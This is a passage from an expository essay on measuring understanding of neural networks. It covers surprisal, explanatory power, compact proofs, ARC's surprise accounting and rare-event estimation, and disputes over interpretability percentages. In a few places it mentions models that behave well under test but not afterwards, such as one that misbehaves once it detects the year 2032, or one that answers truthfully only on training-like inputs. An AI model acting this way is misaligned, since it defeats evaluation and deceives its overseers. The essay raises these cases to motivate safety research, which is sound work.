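| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 3.00 |

Moving from 5% to 50% improves the forecast, lowering average surprisal by 2.90 bits per case, because the observer is no longer confidently wrong. But the cautious observer's average surprisal is still 0.53 bits per case higher than that of someone who forecasts 90%. The difference can be much larger when there are more possible outcomes. Someone who spreads their probability evenly over 1,024 possible answers has a surprisal of 10 bits every time, even if the model nearly always gives the same one.

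Surprisal penalises needless caution because it is a *proper* scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by stating the probabilities they really believe. The divergence is zero if the forecast matches the true probability and positive otherwise, so any other forecast has a higher average penalty. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between the forecast and the outcome, 1 − q if the behaviour occurs and q if it doesn't, forecasters could lower their average penalty by exaggerating. At a true rate of 90%, a forecast of 90% would have an average penalty of 0.18, but a forecast of 100% would have only 0.10.

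Proper scoring doesn't penalise someone for relying on a track record. An observer who has seen a behaviour in 900 of 1,000 cases can forecast it at 90% and average 0.47 bits of surprise without knowing why the model behaves this way. If the rate then drops to 10%, the same forecast averages 3.00 bits, whereas someone who knew what produces the behaviour might have foreseen the change. With Turing's program, a record of past replies wouldn't help an observer predict the reply to a new number.

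### Outputs, dispositions, rare events and unasked questions

People can be surprised by a single output without being surprised by a model's general disposition. Each toss of a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit, though nobody is surprised that about half of a thousand tosses come up heads. Similarly, a chess program's moves may surprise a spectator who correctly expects it to win. Conversely, one occurrence of a behaviour to which we assigned a 5% probability is only mildly surprising, but 900 occurrences in 1,000 cases show that we were badly wrong about the model.

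Average surprisal is a poor guide to rare, extreme events. Suppose a model causes a serious accident once in a million uses, and a forecaster estimates the rate at once in a billion. The mistake adds less than 0.00001 bits per use to the forecaster's average surprisal, so a test of ordinary behaviour would almost certainly miss it. Over a billion uses, however, the model would cause about a thousand accidents instead of the one forecast. Testers who care about such events have to ask about them separately and account for the harm they would do.

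Surprise is hardest to measure when it concerns something nobody had thought to ask about. Surprisal requires a list of possible outcomes. A forecaster might list a correct answer, a wrong answer and a refusal, and give 1% to "anything else". The surprisal is then 6.64 bits whether the model answers in verse or deletes the user's files. Bayesian surprise doesn't solve the problem, because a hypothesis that nobody has considered has no probability to update. The psychological account handles such cases better, because people can find an event hard to explain without having made any forecast. Foster and Keane avoid the phrase "unexpected event" partly because people don't always have expectations about the events that surprise them.

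### Explanatory power as reduced surprise

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, use surprise to grade explanations. On their view, a hypothesis is a powerful explanation of an event to the extent that it makes the event less surprising. A geologist, for example, accepts an ancient earthquake as an explanation of deformed rock layers to the extent that an earthquake would make such deformations less surprising. They list seven conditions that a measure of explanatory power should meet and prove that only one formula meets them all:

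E(e, h) = [Pr(h|e) − Pr(h|not e)] / [Pr(h|e) + Pr(h|not e)]

Here h is the hypothesis and e is the event. The score is 1 if the hypothesis guarantees the event, 0 if it makes no difference to the event's probability, and −1 if it rules the event out.

Suppose a chatbot refuses to say how to kill a frozen computer program, and we suspect that a filter blocks messages containing the word "kill". We initially give the filter a probability of 0.2. The probability of a refusal is 0.9 if there is a filter and 0.05 if there isn't, or 0.22 overall. The refusal raises the probability of a filter to 0.818, and an answer would have lowered it to 0.026. The score is therefore (0.818 − 0.026)/(0.818 + 0.026), or 0.94. Assuming the filter exists also reduces the surprisal of the refusal from 2.18 bits to 0.15 bits.

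A simpler measure would be this reduction of 2.03 bits, which is essentially what the statistician I. J. Good proposed. Schupbach and Sprenger object that Good's measure ignores irrelevant additions to the event. By his measure, Einstein's atomic theory explains Brownian motion, the jittering of particles in a liquid, just as well as it explains Brownian motion combined with the dates of the American green tree frog's mating season. On Schupbach and Sprenger's own measure, adding an unrelated fact moves the score towards zero. If we add the result of a fair coin toss to the chatbot's refusal, the score of the filter hypothesis falls from 0.94 to 0.74.

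The main objection is that a fact can make an event less surprising without explaining it. If a user complains after every refusal and never otherwise, learning of the complaint makes the refusal certain. The complaint therefore scores 1, higher than the filter, although it didn't cause the refusal. Roche and Sober (2022), in *Purely Probabilistic Measures of Explanatory Power*, give a less extreme case in which X causes Y and Y causes Z. With the probabilities they choose, the cause X scores 0.03 as an explanation of Y, while the effect Z scores 0.14.

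Schupbach and Sprenger get around such results by applying the measure only to hypotheses that would explain the event if they were true. Roche and Sober consider this an illegitimate way to avoid a counterexample. The restriction seems reasonable to me if the measure is only meant to grade what we already accept as explanations. But it means that reducing surprise can't be what makes something an explanation.

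The restriction doesn't help with another of Roche and Sober's examples, in which both candidates are genuine explanations. A window breaks because a baseball hit it at 65 miles per hour. We can add that you threw the ball, which they think makes the explanation more powerful. The score doesn't rise, because once we know how the ball hit the window, who threw it doesn't change the probability of breakage. Schupbach and Sprenger could reply that the addition instead explains why the ball was in the air.

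The measure also ignores irrelevant additions to the hypothesis, so the filter would still score 0.94 if we added a hundred pages of unrelated text. A newer method, surprise accounting, also penalizes longer explanations.

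## Measuring an explanation by the surprise it removes

According to one old idea, we understand something when we have a shorter description of it. The program that trained a network is a very short description of that network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, although the trained network has millions of weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording therefore argue that such networks are much easier to understand through the code that makes them than through their resulting properties. They conjecture that the same holds for brains, whose rules of development and learning may be far simpler than their finished wiring.

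The training code explains why a network is good at its task, since it describes a procedure that keeps reducing errors. We learn much less from it about what the network will do. The same hundred lines can produce a network that classifies birds or one that classifies moles, depending on the photographs used for training. Nobody could tell from the code for the modular-addition networks whether a particular run would end with the numbers arranged in circles.

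Adding the data and the random starting point makes the description complete, but not much more useful. AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, learned by playing against itself, so it had no training data. As Michael Winer points out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a short program and a random seed are in principle enough to determine everything about it. But to predict a single move from that description, we would have to repeat the whole training. Winer suggests that a full account of such a network might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but quicker to run. If so, we should judge a description by how little computation it takes to work out the network's behaviour from it, as well as by its length.

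### Short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found a way to measure this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starts, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network and confirmed it in the others. The network's single attention step gives each number a weight that grows about 3.4-fold each time the number goes up by one. The network then copies the numbers to its output in proportion to these weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

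The researchers used this explanation to write computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some value. It is trivial to prove that the accuracy is at least 0%, and running the network on every sequence gives the exact figure if there is enough computing power. They tried 102 strategies, looking for proofs that were short (few arithmetic operations to check) and tight (a bound close to the true accuracy).

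One strategy relies on attention taking a weighted average. To cover the sequence 12, 40, 7, 25, for example, a proof only needs to check simpler sequences that contain 40, end in 25 and use at most one of the other numbers, such as 40, 12, 12, 25. If the network gets all of these right, it must get the original right too. This makes the number of cases grow with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power. Even shorter "sub-cubic" proofs use the rest of the explanation, for instance by treating all numbers well below the largest as if they were the most troublesome one.

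| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved (average) | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The last column shows how many numbers we would still need to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the proof's claims about its structure are correct. Proofs that left fewer numbers to measure tended to be shorter.

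The averaging trick shows how knowledge of a mechanism can tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts. When a setting y is 0, the first part is 0 and the second is about 10, and when y is 1, the values are swapped. The score is always about 10, but adding the worst case for each part gives 0 + 0, which can't occur because y would have to be 0 and 1 at once. If we know that the second part depends almost entirely on y, we can move its average for each value of y into the first part, so that only the small remainder needs a separate worst case.

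Among proofs of similar length, the bound also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. This is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard compact proofs as a way to score a mechanistic explanation on both accuracy and simplicity. An explanation does not score better for merely sounding right. The method is also demanding. Gross and colleagues had a nearly perfect network and a good explanation of it, but their shortest useful proofs still guaranteed an accuracy about 30 points below the network's actual accuracy.

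### Why proofs may not scale

The lost points come from small errors. In the table of scores that determines how much attention each number gets, the main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next, so ignoring the rest causes little error. But the table is the product of several matrices, and when the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless.

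The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded the project, expects this problem to rule out proofs for large networks. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to cover every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. These interactions usually have no overall effect, but it is notoriously hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, mathematicians have never proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although nobody seriously doubts it.

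When we can't prove how a model behaves, the centre proposes estimating its behaviour with a heuristic explanation. Such an explanation assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and we revise it when someone finds more. For example, we can treat the digits of π as random and estimate that one in ten is a 0. Interpretability researchers already reason this way informally. If they find that one neuron detects curves and feeds a later curve detector, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal unless they have a reason to suspect one. Gabriel Wu wrote a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number, and the explanation's estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

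The drawback of a heuristic estimate is that it can turn out to be wrong. A proof that a network is at least 70% accurate stays true whatever anyone discovers later, but the reliability of a heuristic estimate of 99% depends on how thoroughly someone has searched for hidden structure.

### Surprise accounting

If heuristic explanations aren't proofs, we need another way to tell good ones from bad. The centre's method, surprise accounting, measures how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation for it, and charges for the explanation as well:

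total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the fact given the explanation

Both parts are measured in bits, as surprisal is. The first counts the coincidences that must hold for the explanation to be true of the system. The second is the surprisal of the fact for someone who accepts the explanation. The two parts correspond roughly to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but unlike those, they share a unit, so we can add them.

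The centre's worked example is a circuit with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both of its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses a value. The circuit has a top half and a bottom half, which receive the same eight inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more combine the results, and one combines those two outputs. A final OR gate combines the outputs of the two halves. The AND, OR and NOT gates seem to be placed at random, but the circuit always outputs TRUE.

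There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, we give each output an even chance of being TRUE, so each one carries 1 bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits.

The easiest thing to notice is that the last gate is an OR. An OR gate with two random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415, bits of surprise, and all 256 carry 106.25 bits. We add 1 bit for the explanation, because the gate could as easily have been an AND. The total is 107.25 bits.

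Next we compare the NOT gates in the two halves. Where an input enters the top half through a NOT gate, it enters the bottom half without one, and vice versa. Everywhere else, the halves match. So the two halves always receive opposite values, a correlation of −1. If a first-layer gate is an AND in one half and an OR in the other, the outputs are still opposite, but if both gates have the same type, the outputs agree as often as they differ. We haven't looked at the types yet, so we treat the two cases as equally likely, and the correlation shrinks to −0.5. The next two layers of gates each halve it again, to −0.25 and then −0.125.

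The final OR gate outputs FALSE only if both halves are FALSE. For unrelated halves, the chance of this is 0.25. With a correlation of −0.125, it is 0.25 × 0.875, or about 0.219, so the chance of TRUE rises from 0.75 to 0.78125. The 256 outputs now take 91.17 bits. But the explanation covers 15 pairs of wires, and each pair could have matched or differed, so it takes 16 bits, 15 more than before. The total is 107.17 bits, which is hardly an improvement.

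Finally, we compare the AND and OR gates. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and the reverse. There are seven such pairs, which adds 7 bits. We can now apply De Morgan's law, which says that "not (A and B)" is the same as "(not A) or (not B)". Applying it layer by layer shows that the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE, and the outputs now take zero bits to specify.

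| What we have noticed | Explanation | Outputs given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 bits |
| The pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 bits |
| The pattern of AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 bits |

The circuit's designer chose the top half at random and made the bottom half its exact negation, so apart from flukes there is nothing left to find. In general, the centre judges whether a better explanation might exist by comparing the total surprise with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. If the two match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

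I think the third row of the table shows a problem with automating this. The centre hopes to find explanations by gradient descent, lowering the total surprise in small steps. But the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and saves 15.08, so a search that kept only clear improvements would probably discard it and miss the 84-bit saving it makes possible at the next step.

### Lookup tables and reference classes

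A lookup table is a bad explanation of this circuit. It would list 256 outputs at 1 bit each and leave nothing unexplained, so the total would be 256 bits, the same as with no explanation. But if a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, there may be no explanation with a lower total than the table's, and the centre then considers the table good enough. A table might have been an adequate explanation of the modular-addition network while the network was memorising its training examples, but a poor one once it had learned to calculate.

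On most of the philosophical accounts, by contrast, a lookup table never amounts to understanding. I find the centre's answer more reasonable for memorised facts. If a network associates a name with a birthday only because the two appeared together in its training data, someone who knows the list of names and birthdays isn't missing a deeper explanation.

Surprise accounting is similar to minimum description length, a statistical principle for choosing the model with the shortest combined description of the model itself and of the data given the model. A statistician applying this principle to the circuit's 256 outputs would replace the circuit with a much simpler one that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. Surprise accounting doesn't allow this replacement, because its purpose is to explain why the given circuit behaves as it does.

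The weakest point of this method is that its numbers depend on the collection we imagine the circuit came from, which the centre's researchers call a reference class. The final OR gate counts as 1 bit only because we assumed that AND and OR gates are equally common in that collection. If 90% of the gates were ORs, the final gate would count as just 0.15 bits. But mismatched pairs of gates would be rarer, with a probability of 0.18, so the seven pairs would count as 17.3 bits instead of 7. The total for the same explanation of the same circuit would rise from 23 bits to about 32.

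For a circuit this small, any sensible choice of reference class favours the full explanation, but it is unclear which class to use for a trained network. Researchers at the centre have acknowledged that their choice is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem is unsolved. Until it is solved, a total in bits is useful for comparing explanations that share a reference class, but is not an absolute measure of how well anyone understands a network.

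### Estimating rare events

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has relied mostly on a more practical test, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. Researchers usually estimate how often a network does something by sampling, which means running it on random inputs and counting. The principle is a conjecture that every network has an explanation that would let us estimate this frequency from the network's structure at least as accurately as sampling does, with the same amount of computing.

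The estimate has to be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not formally defined. The basic rule is never to assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that a program outputs 0 on average, and we then try a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. A mechanistic estimate can include those hundred results, but the original estimate has to stand for all other inputs until someone supplies a structural reason to change it. Ordinary sampling would instead lead us to conclude that the output is nearly always 1.

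A model can behave well in every test but not afterwards. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Random tests would never reveal the problem. Even without deception, some failures are too rare to show up in samples but could become common when circumstances change.

Knowing the structure behind a rare event can make its probability much easier to estimate. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the chance of a disaster is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who didn't know about the conditions would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate that chance, while someone who did could measure each condition separately, with about three million samples in all.

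Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, showed that the average output of a network with random weights can be estimated without running any inputs through it. Their method starts from a mathematical description of all the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It tracks the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and sometimes finer details of how they depart from a bell curve. They proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, the advantage over sampling at high precision grows in proportion to the network's width. At a width of 256, the best versions had a squared error around 1,000 times smaller than sampling with the same amount of computing for networks with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times smaller for those with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did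 worse than sampling.

They also estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold. Their method used about as much computing as drawing 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, its typical error was under 30%. Sampling with the same amount of computing would have a 99% chance of producing no such event, which would give an estimate of zero. Even one occurrence would make the estimate 100 times too high. The method outperformed the other methods down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

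However, these networks were untrained. The default assumption of no structure is correct for random weights, so the experiment shows that the default works but not what to do when a network has structure. When Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, the method was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its guarantees stop applying once the weights are no longer random.

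### Ten weights, and 432

Even tiny trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo* (2026) presents networks from the centre's research that have between 8 and 1,408 adjustable numbers. The best-studied ones take a list of numbers and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these networks reads two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. It has ten weights and is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. By analyzing it, the researchers were able to build a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. In that version, after the first number is read, one neuron holds the number if it is positive, and another holds its size if it is negative. The network then subtracts the first number from the second, and the sign of the result gives the answer. The trained network does nearly the same. The possible pairs of inputs fall into six regions, and in each the network compares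 one multiple of the first number with another multiple of the second.

The surprise accounting for this network totals 40 bits. The researchers checked the signs of the ten weights and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, which adds 14 bits. In four regions, they checked which multiple was larger, which adds 4 bits. In the other two, the network is accurate only because the multiples are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, and each of these coincidences adds 11 bits. Almost no surprise remains about the network's accuracy. Training plausibly had to do about 40 bits' worth of selection to produce such a network, so the researchers consider it fully understood.

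The researchers more or less understand another network, which has 32 weights and is right 98.5% of the time. The next one they studied has 432 weights, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its sixteen neurons do. One computes the largest number so far, excluding the most recent, and the others compute similar maxima with something left out or subtracted. Most of the other eleven neurons have dense connections that the researchers couldn't interpret, and the partial explanation doesn't yield a good estimate of the network's accuracy. They think matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. Checking region by region, as they did for the smallest network, is infeasible here because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

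Later in 2026 the Alignment Research Center offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better methods for random networks, and its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes even this first step as incomplete. Winer writes that the centre doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in an estimate. He also thinks researchers may need to watch the structure form during training, since most cryptographers believe a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn anything from its code except what it outputs. So Lillicrap and Kording may be right that the explanation lies in training, although the useful part would be a record of one particular run rather than the hundred lines of code.

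In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, writes that he thinks it very likely that every computational behaviour has a good explanation. He sees a less than even chance that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and about a 10% chance that the centre will achieve its most ambitious goals in time. He notes that although anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, nobody can yet derive that figure from how the model works.

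### From known facts to new ones

Surprise accounting scores explanations of facts we already know. In the circuit example, we knew from the start that all 256 outputs were TRUE. If we had tried only 20 inputs, the total would be 20 bits with no explanation, 1 + 8.3 = 9.3 bits with the explanation based on the final OR gate alone, and 23 bits with the full explanation. The OR gate explanation would have the lowest total, but it gives each untested input only a 75% chance of producing TRUE. If we relied on it, the other 236 outputs would add 98 bits of surprise. The full explanation has the lowest total only after about 53 tests.

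Someone who compares the two halves of the circuit, though, can see without testing any inputs that the output must always be TRUE. They can also predict that replacing the final OR gate with an AND would make the output always FALSE, which nobody could learn from a record of 256 TRUEs. The explanation reduces surprise about new cases because it accounts for all the gates, and the gates are the same for every input.

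An explanation that covers only part of the mechanism may leave us unable to predict some mistakes. In the networks that find the largest of four numbers, the copying step is reliable for numbers above about 6 but not always for smaller ones. With random inputs, all four numbers are below 7 in only about one sequence in 7,000, so this flaw hardly affects the networks' accuracy or any proof of it. A user who entered only small numbers might see many more mistakes. "It attends to the largest number and copies it" explains the 99.92% accuracy well, but we would need the detail about small numbers to predict those mistakes.

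The centre's first statement of its principle had a version of the same problem, because an "explanation" could satisfy it by containing the answer to the one question asked. The revised principle requires the explanation to support good estimates, at least on average, for many questions that nobody chose in advance. The explanation may be as long and unreadable as the network, because an algorithm, not a person, will use it. So people might be less surprised by a network without understanding it any better, much as with the oracle, except that they would also get estimates for events nobody has ever seen.

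Christiano hopes that someone who knows why a model does well in training can tell when it will stop doing well. For example, the model might give true answers only when its inputs appear to come from training. But an explanation has a limited size, so its makers have to choose which facts it covers. David Matolcsi, who has worked with the centre, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that nobody knows how to make this choice and that nothing interesting can be explained without it. As with average surprisal, a very rare behaviour adds almost nothing to the total, so a search for the lowest total may leave it out. Researchers at the centre have suggested adjusting a finished explanation to focus on a particular rare event, but someone would first have to think of the event.

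## How much of a large model is understood

Someone who claims to understand 90% of a model may mean that nine in ten of its neurons have a recognisable function, or that their explanation, run in place of the model, retains most of its performance. They may also mean that they can account for most of the model's behaviours, or that their explanation removes most of an observer's surprise. The same model can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

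### One network, several percentages

Suppose a bank uses a network of 100 neurons to screen payments, and the network blocks 2% of them. Researchers find that 95 of the neurons each respond to one recognisable thing, such as a round amount or a payment made at night. The other five combine these signals, and nobody knows how. The researchers can explain one kind of blocked payment, because they have found that the network stops every payment of more than $10,000 to someone the customer has never paid before. These make up half of the blocked payments. The other half consists of nine kinds that customers have complained about and nobody can explain.

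The explanation so far amounts to "block large payments to new people and allow everything else".

| What the researchers count | Score |
|---|---|
| Neurons with a recognisable job | 95% |
| Decisions that the explanation reproduces | 99% |
| Improvement over always guessing "allow" | 50% |
| Kinds of block accounted for | 10% |
| Surprise removed, for someone who gave "allow" and "block" equal chances | 92% |
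| Surprise removed, for someone who knew that 2% of payments are blocked | 43% |

Always guessing "allow" matches 98% of the network's decisions, so the impressive 99% is only half of the possible improvement. The last two scores also depend on the starting point. An observer who knows only the 2% rate has an average surprisal of 0.141 bits per payment, and the explanation lowers it to 0.081. An observer who starts with even odds has 1 bit per payment to lose. (Surprise accounting would also charge for the explanation, which would lower both scores.)

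The scores can also differ in the other direction. A clerk who had handled complaints for years might be able to describe all ten kinds of block without having examined any of the model's neurons.

Behaviours are the hardest to count. The bank's list has ten entries only because customers complained about ten kinds of block. Nobody has a complete list for a chatbot, so "90% of its behaviours" has no definite meaning unless someone first specifies which behaviours to count.

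### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

For years, counting interpretable neurons seemed a hopeless way to measure how much of a network was understood. In InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores the features as overlapping patterns across the same neurons.

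Two neurons can store three features in this way. Let feature A set the two activations to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). On a graph, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adds the results. If only A is present, the check for A gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, so a later part that ignores negative values detects only A. If A and B are both present, their checks give only 0.5 each. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and every check gives 0.

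So the scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. The drawback is that each neuron's activation changes with several features rather than just one. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models) publishes interpretability work, had shown that superposition can arise naturally in training when the useful features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. They suggested either building models without superposition or recovering the hidden features with a technique called dictionary learning.

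Sparse autoencoders do the second of these. They have many more units than the model has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. In the example, an autoencoder with three units could learn the three arrows. When one feature was present, only one unit would be active, whereas describing that feature with the original neurons usually takes two numbers.

In practice the copies are imperfect, and the usual way of scoring them understates the problem. Suppose a language model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 12.0 if researchers set one layer's activations to zero and to 2.5 if they replace the activations with the autoencoder's version. The autoencoder has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95%. But zeroing a whole layer damages a model so badly that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) proposed instead estimating how much computing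 it would take to train a model that performs as badly as the one with the autoencoder inserted. By that measure, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually wasted more than 90%, and sometimes more than 99%, of the computing used to train the model. Later improvements in a model's loss are small and take a lot of computing, and they may depend on exactly the features that the autoencoder misses.

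Even so, if superposition is real, some tool of this kind may be the best option available. But mixed neurons don't prove that superposition is real. A network with only two features and two neurons could store one feature as (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons would then look mixed, even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The case that networks are already clean

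In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who had helped build the case for superposition while at OpenAI, argued that the field had misread its main evidence. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* presents this view as a working hypothesis and starts with InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. The original layer had apparently been unreadable because the network's design made deep layers learn badly and because the tools for looking at them were weak.

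Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they run out of neurons, the small versions should have been full of such neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. A small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is good evidence against superposition in that network, because the two theories predict different effects of changing its size.

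Two of the most famous examples have also been reinterpreted. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and cars share. In the other example, a network seemed to store a car feature among unrelated dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now says no later part of the network reads the combination.

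The essay's estimates for language models come from preliminary audits of "neuron poles", meaning a neuron's positive and negative activations, which are explained separately. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were similar in models with trillions of weights. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

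Some of that increase is due to better tools and different models, but some may come from a broader idea of what counts as a single job. Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's job branches out. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. One could easily invent a story like this for almost any two triggers, so the better evidence is that Cammarata watched neurons develop this way during training.

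Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on such choices. A neuron that detects the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so an auditor who counts weak activations will list more functions for it. The essay treats a single score as a rough guide and includes one mainly because early reviewers felt lost without a number.

Other work has also found neurons more useful than their reputation suggests. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders. Sparsity had been a main reason for preferring autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons chosen for their apparent functions to detect harmful text. They generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than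 classifiers trained on labelled examples. Wrong labels for the neurons would have been little help in choosing detectors, so this result is modest evidence that the neurons' labels are accurate.

A stricter check would compare the 90% with the score of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested so many places that some were bound to match by chance. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders and several other interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. In BERT, described above, people found patterns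 in random directions about as often as in real neurons. Cammarata's growth histories and the detection results give some protection against this problem, but the 90% would be more informative alongside the figure for a comparable set of random directions.

### How many neurons at once?

Goodfire researchers followed the essay with a technical paper in November. They studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many groups of neurons, called "experts". For each token, they kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

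That seems to remove 92% of the work of explaining the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted neurons instead of shares in 23 open models of different sizes. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

| Model family | Range of sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
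| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number of neurons needed to produce one token rose about twentyfold, to 286,000. The share needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. Even someone with a perfect label for every neuron would still have to work out how those 286,000 combine to produce the token.

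The 7.8% is also favourable because Goodfire's test left one always-active expert untouched. With that expert included, inneratom-ai found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. A different rule, which ranks all the neurons together, lowers this to 12%. Bushnaq's point about loss also applies here, since a 2.9% rise may mean a large drop in capability for a well-trained model.

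More fundamentally, the test runs the model's own neurons, leaving out the ones with little activity, rather than replacing the model with an explanation. It measures how many neurons an explanation would have to cover, and a person could get that result without knowing what any of them do.

### Ninety percent or 0.01%

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, all three reactions appear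 in the MIT Technology Review article.

It isn't clear from the summary what Hilton's percentage is a percentage of. But the centre's published work suggests a standard by which it would be reasonable, or perhaps even too high. An explanation meets that standard if it leaves almost no surprise about how well a network performs. The largest network that the centre's researchers more or less understand by this standard has 32 weights. In Qwen3-32B, 0.01% of the weights would be 3.2 million, or 100,000 times as many.

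Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can therefore both be right. Every transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied is a simple switch, so someone could recognise every part without knowing how the chip runs Donkey Kong. Similarly, the bank's researchers could label their last five neurons "combines the other signals" and raise their neuron score to 100% without explaining any more blocked payments.

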